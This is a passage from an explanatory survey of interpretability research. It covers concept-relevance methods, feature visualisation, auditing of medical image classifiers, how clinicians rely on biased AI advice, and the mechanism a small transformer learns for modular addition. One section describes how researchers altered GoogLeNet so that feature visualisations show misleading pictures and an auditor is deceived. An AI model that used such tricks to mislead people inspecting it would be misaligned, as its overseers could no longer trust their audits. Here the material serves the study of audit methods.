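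With CRP, participants recognised the border's influence in 89.1 percent of the cases where it existed and ruled it out in 72.6 percent of the others. The figures were 74.9 and 52.6 percent for GradCAM, and 53.7 and 49.7 percent for Integrated Gradients, about the same as guessing. SHAP and plain LRP fell in between. The Integrated Gradients group was nevertheless the most confident, and participants rated CRP the least clear of the five methods.

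This is better evidence than a set of good-looking heatmaps, and CRP's large lead is unlikely to be due to chance. But CRP's inventors also designed the test, and they told participants which flaw to look for, whereas nobody had told the researchers about the watermarks. The CRP group also received example images along with its heatmaps, so we can't tell from the study which of the two made the difference. Even with CRP, participants blamed the border in more than a quarter of the cases where it had no influence.

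### Synthetic pictures of what a unit responds to

CRP's examples are real photographs, whereas a better-known technique, feature visualisation, generates a picture. It starts with random noise, computes the gradient of a unit's activation with respect to every pixel, changes the pixels to increase the activation, and repeats. The results are often striking, with feathers or dog faces appearing among swirls of colour.

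*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that visualisations of what a unit responds to can be completely wrong. The researchers added a few units to GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, including a detector that told photographs from synthetic images with 99.49 percent accuracy. The detector let only a feather unit's signal through for photographs, and only a doughnut unit's signal through for synthetic images. The combined unit responded to feathers in real photographs, but its visualisation showed a doughnut. Altering the whole last layer this way reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

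A second trick, which needed no detector, made all 512 units of a layer in another network, ResNet-50, produce nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy. An auditor who relied on these visualisations would therefore be easy to deceive.

Most networks contain no such traps, so the researchers also examined GoogLeNet in its original form. They generated visualisations for its output classes, fed them back into the network and compared the activations with those for real photographs. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisation for a cat class was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be, and similarity rose only in the last third.

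Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one network and one way of generating the pictures, but the result does undermine the assumption that a network processes a visualisation along the same path as the photographs it is supposed to represent.

They also proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing which inputs produce a unit's highest and lowest activations does not guarantee better predictions for new pictures than always guessing the midpoint. If the activation ranges from 0 to 1, a guess of 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. No method of predicting from the two extremes can guarantee a smaller error, because many different functions share the same extremes. The proof concerns the worst case, as does the impossibility theorem for attributions, whose lead author,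 Blair Bilodeau, also worked on this proof.

CRP avoids the problem of synthetic images, but it also explains a channel using pictures from one end of a scale. Geirhos and colleagues point out, citing later work, that real examples can be tampered with too. They recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

### Are newer networks easier to understand?

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether people learn anything from such examples, using more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new photographs activated it more. A participant who guessed would be right half the time.

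Participants scored about 80 percent on all nine networks when the reference images were photographs, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. Larger networks might have been expected to be easier to interpret because they have more units, so each unit could stand for a single thing. Synthetic visualisations helped less than photographs for every network tested with both.

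The 80 percent also overstates how well participants understood the unit, because the two photographs they chose between came from the extreme ends of its activation range. In two networks, the researchers repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Scores dropped sharply with real reference images and almost to chance with synthetic ones. Participants had learned what the images that most strongly activated the unit looked like, but little about how it responded to other images.

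This matters for CRP because a channel can contribute to a decision without being near its maximum, so a name based on a dozen top examples may not fit what the channel responds to in a particular photograph. Examples chosen by relevance may be better guides, but Zimmermann and colleagues did not test them. They also assume that single units are the right things to examine, and a unit that responds to both cats and cars would do badly no matter which examples people saw.

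### Relevance in transformers

LRP needs different rules for transformers. Attention multiplies quantities that are all computed from the input, so there is no fixed weight by which to divide the relevance. Transformers also use softmax, a function that turns raw attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and normalisation layers, which rescale whole vectors. Researchers had been adapting LRP to these networks for years. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), for example, used it to rate attention heads. But according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions did not pass relevance through the feedforward blocks.

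Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived a rule for each troublesome operation:

- When two quantities are multiplied, each receives half the relevance. This is their Shapley value with a baseline of zero, the same equal split as between the workshop's frame and wheels.
- For the softmax, input i receives xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ), where sᵢ is the i-th output and the R's are the relevances of the outputs. A constant term absorbs the rest, because a softmax produces non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero.
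- Normalisation layers pass relevance back unchanged.

The researchers tested the method by replacing input words in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and measuring the gap between the two resulting curves of the model's confidence. On next-word prediction with the language model LLaMa 2-7b, AttnLRP scored 10.93. The strongest competitor, which combines attention weights with gradients, scored 9.79, an earlier LRP variant 7.85 and Integrated Gradients 4.05. Randomly assigned relevance scored near zero.

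For an image transformer, almost all of AttnLRP's improvement over the earlier variant came from its noise-reducing rule for linear layers, not from its new attention rules. AttnLRP scored 6.19 and the earlier variant 2.53, but the earlier variant reached 6.06 with the same linear-layer rule. That rule has a parameter that users still have to tune.

Like CRP, AttnLRP assigns relevance to neurons inside the network. The small language model Phi-1.5 completed the prompt "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", and one of the most relevant neurons was active in sentences about cold weather. When the researchers switched that neuron off and strongly amplified another associated with sweets, the model continued the sentence with the sugary treats of a candy store. The neurons can therefore steer the output, but the experiment does not show that they determine it at normal strength, and a handful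 of selected prompts is weak evidence of how often the intervention works.

Later work has made relevance propagation easier to apply. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the graph of operations that standard software already builds to compute gradients. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a method closely related to AttnLRP to score the inputs of a trained forecasting model.

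### A searchable inventory of concepts

Naming channels by eye takes too long for a network with thousands of them. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) automates the job with a second network such as CLIP, which converts images and text into vectors and places an image close to a description that fits it. For each neuron, SemanticLens collects about 30 strongly activating images, crops them with CRP, and averages their vectors. A user can then type "watermark" and get the neurons whose average is closest to the vector for that word. CRP then identifies which of those neurons were relevant to a given decision.

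A search for "person" in an ImageNet classifier turned up a neuron for dark skin, which the network used to recognise steel drums. For the class "ox", the relevant neurons included some for horns and rough fur, but also for palm trees, carts and Indian people, because many training photographs show farmers at work. The researchers checked this with generated pictures that contained no ox. A palm tree, a cart or a person alone rarely caused an error, but when all three appeared together, "ox" was among the network's top five answers in more than half the pictures.

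In an audit of 26 other classes, the classifier relied partly on background or spurious concepts for every class, such as snow for shovels and children for screwdrivers. The researchers decided which concepts were valid. Their judgment about snow is debatable, but few people would defend using a person's skin colour to identify a drum.

The names are less reliable than they look in the search box because they depend on CLIP and on a list of concepts that someone has to supply. The paper describes neuron 179 in the network's third layer as responding to long-furred animals on grass, and later traces the concept "Indian person" to a neuron also numbered 179 in that layer. One of the numbers may be a misprint, or the neuron may respond to both. The preprint's abstract says the method works without human input, but the later summary on Fraunhofer HHI's *SemanticLens* page says "minimal human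 input". The later wording is more accurate because people had to inspect the neurons that matched nothing on the list.

SemanticLens also scores how clear a neuron is by measuring how similar its example images are. In user studies with more than 218 participants, computed scores like this one agreed well with human judgements, with correlations above 0.74. Vision transformers scored worse than the ResNet family of convolutional networks. Unlike Zimmermann and colleagues, Dreyer and colleagues found that better-performing convolutional networks tended to be easier to interpret. However, the two studies measured different things, and a neuron can have 30 very similar top examples yet respond unpredictably to all other images.

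The hardest test was using the named concepts to repair a network. Dreyer and colleagues examined a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and found neurons that responded to rulers, plasters and reddish skin, none of which should affect the diagnosis. They removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer. The network remained highly sensitive to these features, so the removed neurons were not the whole mechanism. A red tint still lowered its accuracy on images without melanoma by more than 20 percent.

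Retraining worked much better. The researchers used the neurons' example images to find training photographs with rulers and plasters, removed those photographs, and pasted artificial rulers and plasters onto others at random so that these objects no longer indicated a diagnosis. The inventory had correctly shown the flaw in the training data, but it did not include every part of the network that had learned from that flaw.

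## Explaining medical classifiers to the doctors who use them

Researchers need doctors to help them determine whether a classifier bases its diagnoses on medically relevant cues. A layperson can tell that a ruler in the picture is no reason to diagnose melanoma, but other cues are harder to judge. For example, brown spots beside a mole may mean nothing, or they may reflect years of sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma.

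In a December 2023 study, dermatologists examined skin-lesion classifiers and identified questionable cues that nobody had reported before. In another study that month, hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with the help of AI advice, and explanations of the advice did not reliably keep them from being misled when it was bad.

### Altering a photograph until the verdict changes

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues published the first study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). They had posted a preprint in May as *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. They audited five classifiers: two from academic research (DeepDerm and ModelDerm), two from smartphone apps (Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection), and a smaller imitation of the winner of a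 2020 melanoma competition.

Heatmaps are poorly suited to explaining dermatology classifiers, because the signs that dermatologists look for, such as several colours of pigment or an irregular pigment network, can occupy the same spot or spread across the whole picture. DeGrave and colleagues instead used counterfactual images, which are altered versions of a photograph that show how it would have to differ for the classifier's output to change.

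To make them, the researchers trained a generator, a network that takes in a photograph x and a target c and puts out an altered photograph G(x, c). The classifier's output f runs from 0 (benign) to 1 (malignant), and the target is one of ten equal steps on that scale, numbered 0 to 9. Training pushes the generator towards three goals:

- The altered picture should look real. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated pictures from photographs, and the generator learns to fool it.
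- The classifier should give the altered picture roughly the target score, so f(G(x, c)) ≈ c/10 + 0.05.
- The change should be reversible. If the original photograph falls in step c₀, then G(G(x, c), c₀) ≈ x.

Suppose a classifier gives a mole a score of 0.23, which falls in step 2. The generator has to produce a version that scores about 0.85 when the target is step 8. It then has to turn that version back into the original when the target is step 2, which discourages it from substituting a different mole.

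The method modified an earlier one, Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration. In the earlier version, the discriminator compared an altered picture only with real photographs that had received the target score. If those photographs often showed hair, training could reward the generator for adding hair, even if hair did not affect the classifier's score. The new discriminator compares altered pictures with real photographs with every score, so training gives the generator less reward for changing anything that does not affect the score.

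The team trained ten generators, one for each combination of classifier and kind of picture. The pictures were either ordinary clinical photographs or dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. A generator made a benign version and a malignant version of each original. The researchers compared these two versions with each other rather than with the original, so that quirks the generator adds to every picture would not count as differences.

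### What the dermatologists saw

After discarding pictures with visible artefacts, the team kept 192 originals, which gave 960 pairs across the five classifiers. Two dermatologists examined the pairs independently, without knowing which picture the classifier had classified as malignant or which classifier was involved. For each pair they decided which picture looked more like a melanoma and recorded every difference they noticed. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words, and the team grouped these descriptions into a list that the dermatologists could use and add to for the remaining pairs.

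| Difference | Effect on the classifiers | Medical standing |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Recognised sign of melanoma |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually more malignant | Recognised sign |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Varies by classifier | May reflect age or sun exposure, but appears in no established guideline |
| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually more benign in dermoscopic images | May hint at where on the body the lesion is |
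| Pink tint across the picture | Varies by classifier | Probably lighting or camera settings |
| Darker surrounding skin | More malignant in clinical photographs | May reflect shadow, camera settings or skin tone |

The dermatologists noted darker lesions more often than any other difference, for all five classifiers. ModelDerm's exception probably arose because its developers had trained it only on clinical photographs.

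The finding about surrounding skin is the most troubling. It was strongest for the imitation of the competition winner, whose training pictures showed only light skin. The generator may not separate skin tone from lighting, so DeGrave and colleagues could not tell which mattered, but either could put patients with dark skin at a disadvantage. Camera makers have often tuned their products to render light skin correctly, and a classifier sensitive to colour balance would be affected by that bias.

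The counterfactuals also helped to show which individual mistakes were reasonable. In one false alarm, Scanoma reacted to dark pigment and an atypical pigment network, and the dermatologists among the authors said they would have ordered a biopsy. In another, it reacted partly to a lack of visible grooves in the surrounding skin, which is a much worse reason to suspect cancer.

Geirhos and colleagues found that networks can process synthetic pictures differently from photographs, so the audit needed a check on real images. The team shifted the colours of 20,260 dermoscopic photographs and recorded how the scores changed. DeepDerm rated pinker photographs as more benign and Scanoma rated them as more malignant, as the counterfactuals had suggested. This intervention test succeeded, but it covered only one cue. The researchers had no reliable way to add a pigment network to a photograph without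 changing something else.

The counts also do not measure how strongly each cue affects a score. A subtle change that dermatologists overlook may affect it more than an obvious one. Some cues may have no medical name. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) mentions networks that can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which doctors find hard to do. An audit that relies on doctors' descriptions would probably miss the cues those networks use.

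### Advice from a biased model

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in JAMA, tested whether such a review works.

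Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states reviewed vignettes, or short case descriptions, of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause, and a patient could have more than one. The Hospitalist reports that accuracy was the number of correct diagnoses divided by the total number of assessments, not the share of patients a clinician got entirely right.

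The clinicians' baseline accuracy, measured on two vignettes without AI advice, was 73.0 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 68.3 to 77.8). Each clinician then saw six vignettes with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from deliberately biased models. One biased model, for example, predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. The study randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the predictions and 226 to also see a heatmap over the X-ray.

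| AI advice | Change from baseline, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no heatmap | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, no heatmap | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With biased advice, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so heatmaps may have helped somewhat or made things slightly worse. They were not enough to offset the harm from biased advice. Even at the favourable end of the interval, clinicians with biased advice and heatmaps were 4.9 points less accurate than with no AI. On the central estimates, one case with biased advice cancels the gain from about two cases with standard advice if clinicians see heatmaps, and from about four if they don't.

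Clinicians could have used the heatmaps to spot a problem with the model that relied on age. Its heatmaps highlighted bones, which lose density in old age, instead of the lungs, where pneumonia would appear. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

Over-reliance means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, and the tendency behind it is called automation bias. *Inequity in imaging*, a statement from a subcommittee of the European Society of Radiology, cites other studies in which incorrect AI advice led radiologists to make errors on mammograms, lung nodules and chest X-rays.

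### Judging a model and judging a patient

The dermatologists could identify bad cues from explanations, while many of the hospital clinicians could not. These findings don't contradict each other, because the two groups had different tasks. DeGrave lists auditing AI systems and giving feedback to human decision-makers as separate applications of explainable AI.

Even for the classifier whose counterfactuals most often differed in pinkness, the dermatologists noted the difference in only 42 percent of dermoscopic pairs. Someone who saw a single pair could easily miss it or be unable to tell it from the other changes. An auditor can compare a hundred pairs, and across that many the pattern is hard to overlook.

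A clinician treating one patient has only that patient's heatmap to judge from. To benefit from it, she has to notice that the highlighted area is odd, work out what the model might be measuring there, conclude that the prediction is unreliable, and then diagnose the patient as if she had never seen the prediction. The second step is hard because a heatmap can highlight bones without showing that the model is using them to estimate age. A single odd heatmap is also weak evidence against a model, since a generally sound model may produce one too. The case for distrust becomes strong when the heatmaps highlight bones in many patients, but someone who reviews that many heatmaps is already auditing the model.

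Explaining a medical classifier can help its developer more than the doctor who uses it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care, in which a visit from a priest was a strong predictor. A developer learns from this that the model may fail if visiting habits change, and can remove the variable, but a doctor learns little about how to treat the patient.

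Still, the two studies are hard to compare directly because they also differ in the type of explanation, the disease and the participants' specialty. Neither gave counterfactual images to a clinician with a patient to diagnose. Jabbour and colleagues knew exactly what was wrong with their biased models because they had built in the biases, but DeGrave and colleagues did not know their classifiers' flaws in advance, so nobody knows how many the dermatologists missed.

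### Do explanations improve decisions?

The broadest recent evidence is *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis of 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. It covers many kinds of task, including medical ones. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.61). But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52).

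Gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002), but this analysis compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better models or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage.

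The gains are also hard to interpret because they were largest where the AI alone was better than the person alone. There, people improve just by deferring to the AI, so an explanation that makes them more deferential will raise their average score without helping them tell good advice from bad. To detect this, researchers have to look separately at cases where the AI is wrong.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, compared a prediction alone with three kinds of explanation: similar images, a heatmap, and a plain-language account from a language model. In the experiments, 623 lay people judged whether a mole was cancerous, and 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of listing possible diagnoses for a skin condition.

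Lay participants were more accurate with all the explanations, but largely because they deferred to a good model, according to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. They deferred most when given the language model's explanations, which made people more confident in their wrong answers and which people found more convincing when they were vague. The physicians coped better with wrong advice and did best with the prediction alone.

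This seems to conflict with the JAMA study, in which trained clinicians followed bad advice. But in the later study, Xu and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, showing its suggestion first led to worse outcomes in both groups, including the physicians. The kind of error may also matter. The JAMA study used models with a built-in bias, whereas the dermatology experiments used a model designed to be fair across skin tones, whose errors may have been easier to catch.

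Medical students seem to resemble the lay participants. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations significantly reduced their accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. After misleading explanations, the students were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

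### Poor explanations or poor training

One could object that these experiments tested bad explanations. Jabbour concluded that clinicians need better explanation tools. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyzes two earlier experiments and partly supports this objection. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, all three types of explanation reliably helped. When they had to judge whether a text was positive or negative, explanations helped little, because they contained hardly any information that people lacked. On this account, an explanation is useful to the extent that it adds to what the user already knows, and a heatmap over the lungs gives a physician very little information about pneumonia.

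Making explanations clearer or more like a doctor's own reasoning would not necessarily solve this problem. Lay people deferred most to the language model's explanations, which were in plain language. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports on a system that gives its reasons in text and marks the relevant regions. Compared with conventional AI, it significantly increased dermatologists' trust in the system and their confidence in their diagnoses. This helps when the system is right, but it could also make doctors more likely to accept its mistakes.

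The argument about training is harder to assess because there is little evidence. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* recommends teaching radiologists to read explanations critically and not as proof. But *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) could draw on only ten studies that gave participants feedback on their performance during the main task, and only four of those included explanations. Knowing which flaw to look for may have helped the participants in the test of Concept Relevance Propagation, but they were judging a classifier, which is closer to an auditor's task than a clinician's.

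Changing the order of work may be easier than changing the explanation. Zewe suggests requiring users to give their own diagnosis before showing them the AI's other possible diagnoses. Hospitals could also tell clinicians before they start if an audit has found that a model overestimates pneumonia in patients over 80. No group in the JAMA study received such a warning, so the study does not show whether a one-sentence warning would have protected clinicians better than a heatmap for every patient.

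## A small network understood in full: addition modulo 113

Nobody could check the dermatologists' list of cues against a complete account of what the skin-lesion classifiers compute, because no such account exists. A nearly complete account does exist for a much smaller network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to add two numbers modulo 113 and claimed, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, to have fully reverse-engineered its method from its weights and activations. Later researchers have tested how complete that explanation is.

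### The task and the delay

Addition modulo 113 keeps only the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network received two numbers between 0 and 112, followed by an equals sign, and had to output the answer. Each number was a separate token with its own learned vector, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

The transformer had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons in its feedforward block. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so weights stay large only where they reduce the error enough to offset the shrinking.

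The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on new pairs, so it had memorised the answers. Its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this kind of delayed generalisation in *Grokking*, and it is named after the paper's title.

### Addition by rotation

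Modular addition is easy on a circle. If the numbers from 0 to p − 1 are spaced evenly around it, each corresponds to an angle, and adding two angles gives the angle of the sum modulo p, because a full turn returns to 0. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this wraparound with a clock face, where 1 follows 12.

The trained network uses several such circles. On the circle with frequency k, moving from one number to the next takes k/p of a full turn. Write w for 2πk/p. The network first converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), and then combines them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

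cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)  
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

A similar identity compares the result with each candidate answer c and gives cos(w(a + b − c)). This cosine is largest, at 1, when c is the right answer. The network adds up the cosines from its different frequencies, so the logit of c is roughly proportional to

Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, so the right answer is 1. These are the scores for every candidate:

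| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62, so a little noise could give a wrong answer the highest score. With all three frequencies, the right answer scores 3 and every other answer scores −0.5.

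For p = 113 the problem is worse. At k = 14, a candidate that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer. At k = 35, the same candidate scores −0.990. If the network's five frequencies had equal weight, this candidate would total about 1.4 and the right answer 5.

The identities require multiplication, but a neuron only adds its inputs and cuts off negative sums. An attention head can multiply, because it weights a vector by an amount that also depends on the input. Nanda and colleagues found two heads that multiply in this way, each at one frequency. The other two heads mainly amplify the sines and cosines, so the feedforward neurons have to do much of the multiplication.

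### The evidence

The main tool was the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each. A list of 113 numbers has 56 possible frequencies. Only six were noticeably strong in the vectors that represent the input numbers, a concentration very unlikely to arise by chance. Later parts of the network made significant use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

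The matrix that converts neuron activations into logits has the same structure. It consists almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. When the researchers projected the activations onto the ten matching directions, they obtained the sines and cosines of w(a + b), with 93 to 98 percent of the variance explained. The formula with five cosines explained 95 percent of the variance in all of the more than 1.4 million logits. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using products of sines and cosines at a single frequency explained over 85 percent of the variance.

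These fits show that the waves are present, but the network might not depend on them. To test this, the researchers altered the network and measured its loss, the quantity that training reduces. A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
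| Keep only the ten directions in the neuron activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove only those ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing the ten directions made the network perform worse than guessing, while removing everything else slightly improved it. The explanation therefore passes a demanding intervention test. The improvement also shows that the network has some activity that the algorithm doesn't account for, but the loss is so close to zero that this activity doesn't change the answers.

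Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights learned the same algorithm with other frequencies. So did networks with two layers, other primes or more training data, though the cosine formula sometimes fit their logits less closely. In one network trained on 80 percent of the pairs, it explained only 64 percent of the variance.

### What happened before the jump

Because they knew the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for traces of it earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while accuracy on new pairs appears stuck. The restricted loss is the loss when only the waves of the five key frequencies remain in the logits. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. A memorised answer mostly survives this removal because it is spread across many frequencies,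 but an answer the algorithm computed does not.

Until about epoch 1,400, the excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was memorising without the key frequencies. From then until about epoch 9,400, training and test loss hardly moved, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall as the network gradually switched from memorised answers to computed ones. Test loss dropped suddenly only in the final phase, up to epoch 14,000, as the network lost its memorised answers and its weights shrank sharply. The jump in accuracy therefore completed a gradual change that test scores had not shown.

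Weight decay probably drives the change from memorising to generalising. Memorising requires more weight for every additional pair, whereas the algorithm needs the same amount however many pairs there are. The networks never generalised without weight decay or another suitable form of regularisation. When the training set contained at least 60 percent of the pairs, they generalised at once. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Varma and colleagues developed this idea of competing solutions in 2023 and used it to predict "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising. The prediction came true, which supports the idea more strongly than an explanation fitted afterwards would.

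Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. The delay in generalization therefore depends heavily on the training setup, and we should not expect it in every network.

The progress measures are also limited in practice, because the researchers could identify which frequencies to track only from the finished network and had no general way to predict when the jump would come. According to the 2026 survey, researchers still typically derive such measures at the end of training and apply them to earlier checkpoints, and the measures have worked most completely for grokking.

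Why training produces waves is a separate question. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (February 2026) claims to explain this completely for a two-layer network. In its account, weight decay prunes noisy features until a few clean frequencies remain. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026) argues that the question is still not fully answered. It objects that some theories begin by writing the weights as waves, and so assume part of what they should explain.

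### The clock and the pizza

Five months after the first paper, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change in a network's design can change the algorithm it learns. They trained networks to add modulo 59. A standard transformer learned the method above, which they called the clock. In another transformer, they fixed the attention to give both numbers equal weight. Its attention heads could no longer multiply, and it learned a different method, which they called the pizza.

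The pizza method starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 is in the direction of 2. The midpoint of 12 and 4 is in the same direction but nearer the centre, and the midpoint of 10 and 6 is on the opposite side, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and all three midpoints are on the line from 2 to 8. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, and the network determines which line is closest to the midpoint. The lines divide the circle into slices, which give the method its name. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) notes that taking the midpoint is a linear operation, whereas adding angles requires products.

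The weak point is the centre, where all the lines cross. The numbers 11 and 5 also add up to 4, but they are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and gives no information about the answer. The formula for the pizza's logits reflects this:

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The first factor depends on how far apart the two inputs are, and the second is the clock's formula. For p = 7 and k = 1, the pairs (4, 4), (3, 5) and (2, 6) all have the answer 1. The clock's score for that answer is 1 in each case, but the pizza's scores are 1, 0.62 and 0.22. Using several circles helps, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

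Zhong and colleagues confirmed the difference by keeping one circle at a time in the altered network's input vectors. The pizza formula then explained about 99 percent of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75 percent. They also trained many networks with intermediate attention settings and found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock as attention became more variable. In wider networks, the switch occurred at a higher level of variability.

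Both networks answered every pair correctly, so no test of their answers could have told them apart. They are a counterexample to the assumption behind some tests of faithfulness that models with matching predictions reason the same way.

Many of the networks used neither method in a recognisable form. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others arranged them along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these unexplained. Their threshold for a clean circle was strict, so some of the networks that failed it may still have used waves.

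### One algorithm or several?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that clock and pizza are two versions of one procedure. The paper compares this procedure to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

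The theorem needs a modulus with suitable factors, such as 91 = 7 × 13, but 113 is prime. McCracken and colleagues think that networks use an approximate version. A neuron is active when the answer lies in a certain stretch of the circle for one frequency. That stretch contains many candidates, but neurons on other circles respond to different stretches, and the right answer is where they overlap. The researchers prove that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the numbers they counted in trained networks with up to four layers followed that pattern.

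This result is useful because it covers deeper networks and many training runs. But whether clock and pizza are "the same algorithm" depends on how detailed the description is. The paper compares them to two programs that use the same search strategy with different data structures. Predicting which inputs will receive a low logit still requires knowing whether the network uses midpoints.

### Opening the feedforward block

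Nanda and colleagues knew what went into the 512 neurons and what came out. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out that this did not explain how the neurons turned one into the other. Zhong and colleagues had only checked the neurons' output for every possible input, which explains little about how the neurons compute it.

Yip and colleagues studied the pizza network, whose neurons have to convert half the angle of a + b, which is the direction of the midpoint, into the full angle. Let θ be the angle of a + b and γ the angle of a candidate answer. ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Then

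∫ ReLU[cos(θ/2 + φ)] × cos(γ + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(θ − γ)

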